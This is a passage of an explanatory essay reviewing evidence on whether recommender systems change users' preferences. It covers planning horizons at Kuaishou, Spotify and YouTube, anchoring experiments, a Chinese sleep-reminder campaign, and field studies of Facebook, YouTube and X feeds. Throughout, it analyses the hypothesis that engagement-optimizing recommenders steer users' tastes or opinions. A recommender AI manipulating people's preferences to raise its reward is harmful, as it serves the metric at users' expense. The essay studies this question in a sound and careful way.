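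An offline experiment isolated the effect of planning further ahead, using a simulator based on Kuaishou's records. With a simplified version of the recommender that considered only the next return (a discount factor of 0), simulated users came back after an average of 2.001 days. Raising the discount factor to 0.9, which gave weight to later returns as well, cut the average by 2 percent, to 1.961 days.

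Later work at Kuaishou optimizes the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20 percent of users of the short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. Retention is hard to improve partly because many things besides recommendations affect it. *AURO* (2023), which tested another retention method on a short-video platform, notes that other parts of the platform sometimes influence the retention signal.

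Spotify's podcast recommender has the longest clearly stated window, at 60 days. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how the system estimates how likely a person is to try a show and how much they will then listen to it over that period. In a one-week test in twelve markets, it recommended one show to each user. Listening to the recommended shows over the next 60 days was 81 percent higher than in the control group. The system mostly chose different shows from the ones the control group saw.

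Spotify's system predicts a later outcome but doesn't plan a series of recommendations. Still, 60 days is long enough for someone to acquire a taste for a show, and the listening that follows counts as a success for the system. The same success could come from finding a show that suits tastes the person already had. The 81 percent figure covers only the recommended shows, so it isn't comparable with the small changes in total activity at YouTube and Kuaishou.

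### Short windows and slow changes

| System | How far ahead it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, *RecoMind* | about four videos, within a session | plans |
| Pinterest, downstream rewards | the rest of the session or day | predicts |
| YouTube, REINFORCE | 4 to 10 hours | plans, but relies partly on older recommenders' choices |
| YouTube, *Learned Ranking Function* | probably a few days | predicts total later reward and retrains continuously |
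| YouTube, SlateQ | an unpublished number of days | predicts total later engagement and retrains periodically |
| Kuaishou, retention | about 20 visits | plans |
| Spotify, podcasts | 60 days | predicts |
| Facebook, notifications | unpublished | plans |

There is no single figure for how long a taste or an opinion takes to change that we could compare with these windows. A liking for a podcast might develop over a few episodes, while a change in political outlook could take years. The slow effects described in earlier sections give a rough guide. Google's studies of people's willingness to click on ads typically lasted about three months, and Facebook needed a year to find that extra notifications reduced engagement. Those were changes in habits and expectations more than in tastes, but if tastes change at a similar pace, most of the windows in the table would end before much of the gain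 arrived.

A short planning window mainly keeps a recommender from making changes that reduce engagement at first. Suppose that recommending a documentary gives a viewer a new interest, and she watches an extra 0.05 minutes a day from then on. The table shows how many minutes of watching the recommender gains if she watches the documentary for one minute less than she would have watched the alternative, and if she watches it for the same time.

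| Window | One minute less today | Equally long today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| 7 days | −0.65 | +0.35 |
| 60 days | +2.00 | +3.00 |

With a window of a day or a week, the recommender gains from creating the interest only if it loses little or no immediate reward by doing so. The incentive still exists, but it is much weaker than with a 60-day window and harder to distinguish from noise.

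Heavy discounting has a similar effect within a session. The polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation succeeded within 30 posts because later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. With *RecoMind*'s discount factor of 0.75, a click 15 posts later would count just over 1 percent as much as one now, so showing people posts they dislike in order to polarize them would probably not be worthwhile.

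Large changes in a viewer's interests can also build up through small steps that each quickly increase the recommender's reward. If one cooking video makes a viewer slightly more likely to watch another that evening, a session planner can increase its reward by showing it. A year of such evenings might change her interests considerably. Each evening's small change would be steering, since the recommender gained from it before the session ended, but the larger change over the year would be drift, because the recommender was never rewarded for it as a whole.

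Selection by A/B test can also reward effects that appear after the training window ends. But most tests are short, and short tests can give misleading results even about user retention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that, during a test, better recommendations can coincide with a higher rate of users leaving, even though improving quality and gaining users go together in the long run.

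### What the published results leave open

Companies often omit the numbers that would show how strong the incentive is. Facebook's notification paper and YouTube's ranking paper give no discount factor, and SlateQ's time scale is also unknown. Descriptions of rewards are often vague. "Satisfaction" at YouTube and "activity" at Facebook could cover many things, and their weights would affect which changes in users increase the reward.

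A paper about a new model may not state the model's horizon. Meta's *ConnectionMind* (2026) uses a language model and the connections between users to improve video recommendations. In an A/B test, it increased watch time, the number of video sessions and the variety of videos shown. These gains could come from better matching alone, so they are not evidence of planning. A company that doesn't mention long-term training may still do it. The formula that Twitter (now X) released combined predicted responses to individual posts, but it doesn't show how X trains its current system.

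Even a complete description of the algorithm would not show what it had learned. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that reinforcement learning methods can settle on a poor strategy without any sign that something is wrong. A planner with an incentive to change users' tastes may therefore never learn how.

The live results measure engagement, satisfaction and return visits. They don't show how much of any gain came from changes in people's tastes and how much came from variety, habit, trust or a series that people wanted to finish. Farquhar and colleagues' modified reward could help to separate these causes, but a company would first need a way to measure tastes that doesn't depend on clicks.

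## Whether recommendations change preferences or reveal them

Suppose a woman watches twice as many cooking videos in December as she did in January. Russell's argument requires that recommendations sometimes cause such increases by changing what people want. But Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, point out that once a system and its users have influenced each other for a while, no one can know whether the system is serving its users very well or has changed their preferences so that it seems to be.

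The woman's viewing record fits at least five explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What changed | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| New taste | how much she enjoys cooking videos | her enjoyment of a fixed set of videos in January and December |
| Information | what she knows about such videos | what she expects of a video before she watches it |
| Exposure | how many the feed offers her | her viewing when the feed offers a random number of them |
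| Training the feed | her reasons for clicking | her clicks when she believes they won't affect later recommendations |
| Better matching | which cooking videos the feed picks | her response to the January feed's picks in December |

The share of recommended cooking videos that she watches accounts for how many she is shown, but it would also rise if the feed got better at picking cooking videos for her, even if her tastes hadn't changed. A test with the fixed set of videos would still need a randomly chosen comparison group with a different feed, because she might have taken up cooking anyway.

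In an experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, it showed each group more titles from one category, such as television series, in place of other titles. Because the assignment was random, differences in viewing between the groups during those weeks must come from what Netflix showed them. To test whether users' tastes had changed, a researcher would have to offer every group the same titles afterward and see whether the differences remained.

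Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated exposure from information on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. Over six months, the site recommended films from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of films in the first and second groups, so users had to think about films in the second group without seeing them recommended. They left the third group alone.

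Users watched 1.2 percent of the films they were neither asked about nor recommended, about 1.4 percent of those they were only asked about, and about 3 percent of those recommended. Drawing attention to a film therefore accounted for only a small part of the recommendations' effect on viewing. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction.

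When people learn more about what they would enjoy, they can behave as if their tastes had changed. Aridor and colleagues assume that how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed, but that she is unsure of it until she watches. They found evidence that watching one film also teaches people what to expect of similar ones. A few good cooking videos could likewise lead the woman to watch many more without changing her taste.

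To tell whether a recommender has changed a viewer's preferences or revealed them, a researcher needs to know both how much the viewer expects to enjoy a video and how much she does enjoy it. Suppose that in January she expects to rate a typical cooking video 5 out of 10, but gives it 7 after watching. If in December she expects 7 and gives 7, she has discovered a taste she already had. If she instead gave such videos 5 in January and gives them 7 in December, her taste has probably changed. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what people expect of films before they choose. Measuring enjoyment still depends on people's own reports, which a recommender can also influence.

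### Ratings that follow the prediction

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked MovieLens users to rate films they had rated before. Their ratings were consistent when they saw no prediction. When the site showed a "prediction" one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to shift in that direction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some users switched from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. Users also expressed dissatisfaction with inaccurate predictions.

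These users were recalling films they had seen earlier. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a displayed rating also affects people who have only just watched something. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Either before or after the episode, most participants saw a made-up rating of 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, presented as a recommender's prediction for them. The table gives the participants' own average ratings.

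| Prediction shown | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. Among people who saw a prediction before rating, those shown a high one and those shown a low one differed by 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they are given and adjust too little.

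Whether people saw the number before or after the episode made no significant difference. A number that appears afterward can't change how much someone enjoyed watching, and the researchers conclude that anchoring probably happens when people are deciding on their answer. The effect also depended on trust. When the researchers described the recommender as still in early development, the difference between high and low recommendations shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

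In a second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender predicted each person's rating for a show they hadn't seen. The researchers raised or lowered the displayed predictions by 1.5 points. Ratings in the two groups differed by about half a point, or 0.53 standard deviations. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by 0.35 points on average. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), also reports that the effect grows in proportion to the distortion.

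When a site shows users its predicted ratings, anchoring makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. If a prediction is one point too high and raises the user's rating by 0.35 points, the recorded error is only 0.65. Retraining on that rating preserves part of the error, much as in the models of self-fulfilling predictions described earlier.

None of the three experiments tested whether participants later chose different shows or jokes. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) that earlier research found effects on economic behaviour as well as ratings. But someone who buys a product because of a high predicted rating may just trust the prediction. Viewers also have no such number to follow in a video feed that doesn't display predicted ratings.

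### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) reports a field experiment that tracked the effects of a small change to a deployed recommender for two months. The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. To reduce unhealthy late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep.

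The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. When they used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in a person's feed, so each person got at most one boosted reminder. A typical feed on the platform contains about 400 videos a day. Everyone else had the ordinary ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group.

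Because the bonus only raised a video's chances, 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75 percent more time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. The reminders had apparently kept people up. The increase in late-night use shrank after the campaign but was still there eight weeks later. (The table uses weekly estimates, which differ slightly from the daily ones above.)

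| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 5 weeks later | +4.4% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear difference |

People who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign may have responded as the platform intended. Their late-night use was slightly lower than the control group's, though the difference was only marginally significant.

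Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to what the recommender learned. They argue that before the campaign, it showed some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The bonus made it show these people more, and their responses changed what it recommended afterwards.

In their formal model, the system starts with an estimate, m₀, of a person's interest in celebrity videos, while the true interest is θ (theta). On average, new data move the estimate to

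m = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × θ,

where ω (omega) is larger when the data are more informative. The system changes its recommendations only if m differs from m₀ by more than a threshold. Suppose that m₀ is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary data with an ω of 0.1 move the estimate to 0.24, and nothing happens. Campaign data with an ω of 0.5 move it to 0.4, and the feed changes.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9 percent larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's. The shares of anime and celebrity entertainment were 2.5 percent and 0.6 percent larger, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 percent smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most.

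### Do the data exclude a change of taste?

Luo and colleagues' model can't show whether the campaign changed users' tastes or revealed them, because θ is the same before and after the campaign, and nobody measured those tastes directly. The changes in the feed don't distinguish the two possibilities either. If the reminders had given people a taste for celebrity videos, a recommender that learns from clicks would have moved its recommendations in the same direction.

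The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by examining the share of recommended videos that people played. If the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrity content, this share should have risen most in related categories. Instead, it rose slightly in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. They concluded that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. The pattern is fairly good evidence that people had not developed a new taste for celebrities in particular.

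But the share would also rise everywhere if people had become keener on the app in general. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude this, but they consider it unlikely because people did not watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, and because a single short video is a very small intervention. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because it is also surprising that a recommender learned so much from people's responses to one video.

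A more serious rival explanation is that people formed a new habit, since someone who stays up watching videos for a week may keep doing so. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. But the platform's recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who use the app more at night might get more games and anime even if the system has learned nothing new about them. This would also help explain why games gained so much more than celebrity videos.

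As further evidence, the researchers report that celebrity recommendations increased most in the groups that had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, which were the groups they expected the recommender to learn most about. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The platform could have tested the explanation by deleting the campaign week's responses from the training data for a random half of the treatment group. If those people's late-night use had then fallen to the control group's level, that would have meant the cause was what the recommender had learned. If it had stayed high, that would have meant their tastes, or at least their habits, had changed.

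According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender kept people up later by serving tastes they already had. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief change can have lasting effects through the feedback loop, but little evidence that recommenders change what people want.

### Users who plan ahead

People sometimes choose their clicks to influence what they will see next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but ignores it because she doesn't want a feed full of cats. In their model, a naive user does whatever she enjoys most now, while a strategic user maximizes her total enjoyment over all the recommendations to come, even if the recommender optimizes only for the short term.

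To test for such behaviour, the researchers built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's musical tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. In fact, the player chose every song in the sessions at random, so neither the songs nor the participants' tastes can explain systematic differences between the groups.

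Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

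In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them, and some kept separate accounts for different moods. The experiment was short, and its instructions drew attention to the algorithm, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

Users who act strategically make it harder to infer tastes from logs, as Carroll and colleagues proposed to do. If a platform announced it would give more weight to likes, the number of likes might rise sharply without any change in what people enjoyed. A fall in clicks on a topic could mean that people had lost interest in it or that they were trying to keep it from taking over their feeds.

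### Evidence from outside the feed

Instead of relying on logs, researchers can randomly assign people different feeds and then survey them outside the platform. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, did this with a TikTok-like video platform in India. The platform replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Kalra then surveyed more than 8,000 of these users.

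The study focused on "toxic" posts, mainly ones that attack India's Muslim minority. Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 percent less time on the platform. But they became 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that people look for posts that suit their tastes even when the feed doesn't supply them. In the survey, the people who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other apps. The survey found no detectable difference in political attitudes between users of the two feeds.

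The most useful comparison for testing whether exposure creates new tastes is among people who had rarely seen toxic posts. The random feed showed them about 13 such posts in a month, compared with 10 on the ordinary feed, but they did not share more of them. If exposure quickly created a taste for toxic posts, sharing should have increased. However, three extra posts is little added exposure, and people can enjoy posts without sharing them.

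Kalra's results suggest that these tastes are fairly stable over a month. They can't show where the tastes came from, because the people who looked for toxic posts had already used the personalized feed, which may have helped form those tastes over a longer period. Kalra's economic model of the platform assumes fixed preferences, so it can't settle the question either.

### Which changes are objectionable

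Even clear proof that a recommender changed someone's taste wouldn't show that it did anything wrong. Ashton and Franklin point out that people tend to like a type of content more when they see more of it. This effect could lead one person to love opera and another to love gambling videos, and Carroll and colleagues' "natural shift" baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

Ashton and Franklin have also proposed consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to watch videos at 2 a.m. and also wish that she didn't want to. If a recommender strengthens her desire to watch, it changes her in a way she objects to. If another person has always wanted to enjoy classical music, a recommender that gradually gives him a taste for it helps him become what he wants to be.

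It is hard to decide when to ask people whether they approve of a change in their tastes. Before the change, they can't judge tastes they have never imagined having, so the person who came to love opera might have said no. Afterwards, the recommender may have changed both the taste and their opinion of it. A keen viewer of gambling videos, for example, may sincerely say she is glad she found them. If the company also added her approval to the recommender's score, a recommender that optimizes over a long horizon would raise its score by changing what she approves of.

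The answers may also be unreliable. Ashton and Franklin cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered the record of participants' stated views, and the participants often changed their opinions to match. A platform that asked "You enjoy cooking videos. Do you want to keep seeing them?" might similarly lead users to adopt the preference it attributes to them.

Platforms already collect something close to these preferences through their controls. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to describe in their own words what they want to see, and Meta combines these instructions with its other signals. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. In his example, a woman spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The tests are reassuring, but the woman's feed may keep showing her articles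 about the illness. If she asks for these to stop and then reads one more, a system that treats her request as just another signal may start showing her the topic again.

Trattner argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. This would give the user's considered wish priority over their clicks, and an auditor could check whether the topic came back early. It would not help people who never open the settings, or those who have not noticed a change to correct, which may include someone whose interests have narrowed slowly over several years.

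## What field studies of feeds have found

Most field studies of feeds began as tests of a claim about what people see. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalization shows people material that suits them and hides the rest. Researchers now use the term "filter bubble" for a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by personalization. A feed could produce one by matching items to fixed tastes, so finding a filter bubble would not show that a recommender had changed anyone's tastes.

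Critics of YouTube later made a stronger claim, that its recommendations become more extreme over time. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this idea the "rabbit hole" and distinguishes it from the filter bubble, in which recommendations resemble what a person has already watched. Russell's argument needs something like a rabbit hole, in which the person changes along with the recommendations.

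Early studies found that algorithms narrowed people's choices only a little. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the films MovieLens recommended became slightly less varied over time. The narrowing was weaker among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic of Facebook studied the news shared by the friends of about 10 million American users. Facebook's ranking filtered out a little of the news from the opposing political side, but users' own choices filtered out more. Neither study measured opinions, and both took people's tastes and friendships as given, although earlier recommendations might have shaped them.

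### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of outside academics ran experiments that measured opinions. One of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen participants with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. It lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants each on Facebook and Instagram.

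The effects on exposure only partly fit the filter-bubble idea. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that sources sharing a user's politics supplied 53.7 percent of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1 percent of the chronological one. But sources from the opposing side also supplied more of the ranked feed, 20.7 percent compared with 18.7. Ranking had favoured both at the expense of moderate and mixed sources. The chronological feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half.

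People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They did not differ significantly from people who kept the ranked feed in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

In a companion experiment, researchers cut people's exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Removing reshared posts didn't measurably change polarization either. About a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, so extreme filter bubbles were fairly uncommon.

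These results depend on how Facebook was ranking posts at the time. Around the election, Meta took emergency measures that changed the ranking to limit false and inflammatory content. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that these measures had reduced untrustworthy news in the ranked feed during the experiment. This objection most directly affects the finding that the chronological feed contained more such news. The null result on attitudes may also not apply to the ranking that people normally got.

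In the experiment, ranking kept people on the platforms longer without any detectable difference in their opinions, so the extra engagement probably didn't come from steering their opinions. However, both groups had used ranked feeds for years, and they would have brought any lasting changes those feeds had made to their opinions into the experiment.

### Bots and viewers on YouTube

Meta's cooperation made those experiments possible. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) studied YouTube from the outside, using bots that replayed real people's viewing histories.

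The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen records, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

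On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the recommendations pulled people towards extremes. The gap was small for centrist viewers, but each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened it by roughly 0.002 to 0.003 points on the researchers' partisanship scale. Thirty such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09 points, close to the standard deviation across all videos (0.08).

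Other bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not lead viewers towards more partisan videos. It can't test older complaints, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots have no tastes that a recommendation could change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues use "preference" to mean the gap between the person's videos and the bot's, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference.

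The audit therefore measures exposure rather than influence on people, but it is evidence against one kind of steering. A recommender that had learned to make its viewers more extreme would probably show them extreme videos. Even the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which showed partisans opposing posts for a while, later went back to showing them posts from their own side. On YouTube, the gap between person and bot showed no meaningful trend over the 60 videos.

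Liu and colleagues tested human viewers on a site they built to look like YouTube. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For some participants, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides of the issue, while for others, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and 8,883 people took part in this and a related experiment.

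The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points. Slanted recommendations also changed watch time for some moderates. In one study, those who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer, and in another, those who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

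Opinions hardly changed. Most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were conservative shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. A difference of 0.04 would mean about 16 percent of people moving one step on every five-point question. To test the rabbit-hole idea, the researchers also showed people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that did not.

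No algorithm learned from the participants' responses, so these experiments could not show steering. But they help estimate how much a recommender that plans within a single session, such as Pinterest's *RecoMind*, could gain by changing opinions. On these two issues, 23 minutes of slanted videos changed opinions too little for such a recommender to gain much. Choices and watch time changed more, and it could learn from those without affecting anyone's views.

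### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Meta's researchers switched off the algorithm for people who were already using it. If a feed has lasting effects, switching it off may not reveal them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

They could do this without X's help because the site let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab ranked posts and added some from other accounts. In July 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov. When recruited, 76 percent were using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. They paid each person to spend about seven weeks on a feed assigned at random.

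The study amounted to two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who switched off the algorithmic feed with people who kept it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85 percent reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common, and liberal posts were 3 percent more common.

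The table gives the effects on behaviour and attitudes, in standard deviations. A positive number for an attitude means a more conservative or more pro-Kremlin answer. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
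| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. On one question, 41 percent of those who switched the algorithm on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

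Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. About three times as many people took part in that comparison, so a smaller sample does not explain the difference.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. They collected lists of the accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts.

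To isolate this effect, the researchers examined what people would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. That feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. This estimate is less certain because it comes from the smaller group that ran the browser extension, but it shows how a recommender can keep affecting a person's feed after it stops ranking the posts.

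The explanation also fits some experiments in which people stopped using a platform entirely and so lost contact with the accounts they followed. Temporarily deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook reported less support for Trump, but the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

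Other explanations are possible. People had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The experiment also didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so some may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. Following those accounts would then be a result of the change, though it could also have helped the change last.

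Many of the people who switched the algorithm on had probably used a ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced one in 2016 and later made it the default. If that earlier exposure had a lasting effect, it didn't prevent a further shift in 2023, possibly because the later algorithm, or the posts available to it, had a different political slant.

### Did X's feed steer anyone?

The experiment is strong evidence that the feed influenced its users, which is the weakest of the four claims about a feed. The new follows also show part of a feedback loop, because they changed what people would see next. Steering also requires that the changed users bring more engagement later and that training favoured the ranking for that reason.

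The rise in engagement does not establish the first of these. People may have used X more just because the algorithm showed them more popular posts. To separate the explanations, the researchers could have moved everyone to the same feed after the seven weeks and checked whether the difference in engagement lasted.

The other half of the experiment provides a rough substitute. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06. A lasting gain from earlier exposure would produce this pattern. But the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal and opposite effects, and they come from different groups of people. Even if the difference is real, it might come from people following new accounts rather than changing their opinions.

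The experiment provides no evidence about training. A model that only predicts responses to individual posts could favour conservative activists just because their posts get strong reactions. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment, but they cite a study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought it. Only X could find out whether later engagement from users whom the feed had changed influenced its choice of ranking.

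### Hostile posts and what users say they want

Other studies of the same platform help explain how ranking by engagement can favour divisive posts without any plan to change users. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without being told which feed it came from.

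Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more hostility towards the opposing political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets. People also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading a tweet from the ranked feed, but the researchers measured this immediately after each tweet, so the effect may not last.

Users said they wanted tweets like those in the ranked feed only slightly more than tweets like those in the chronological feed (0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. This weakens the demand argument, because what people engaged with was not always what they said they wanted.

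The researchers then re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, mostly because they left out tweets from users' political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore create more of a filter bubble than ranking by clicks, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

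Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single point in time, so they couldn't tell whether hostile tweets changed anyone's later engagement. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 1,256 American X users without the platform's cooperation. The extension moved posts expressing hostility towards the other party, or support for undemocratic actions, up or down. Over ten days, this shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

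This shows that changing only the order of posts can affect attitudes that did not change in either Meta's experiment or the later one on X. The results probably differ because the extension targeted the most hostile posts, while replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If users were worth much more to X when they were more hostile, likes and shares might have fallen. But ten days is a short time for changed attitudes to affect behaviour, and likes and shares are only part of what X counts. Hostility may have a stronger effect on other measures, such as replies.

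### Replies as a feedback loop

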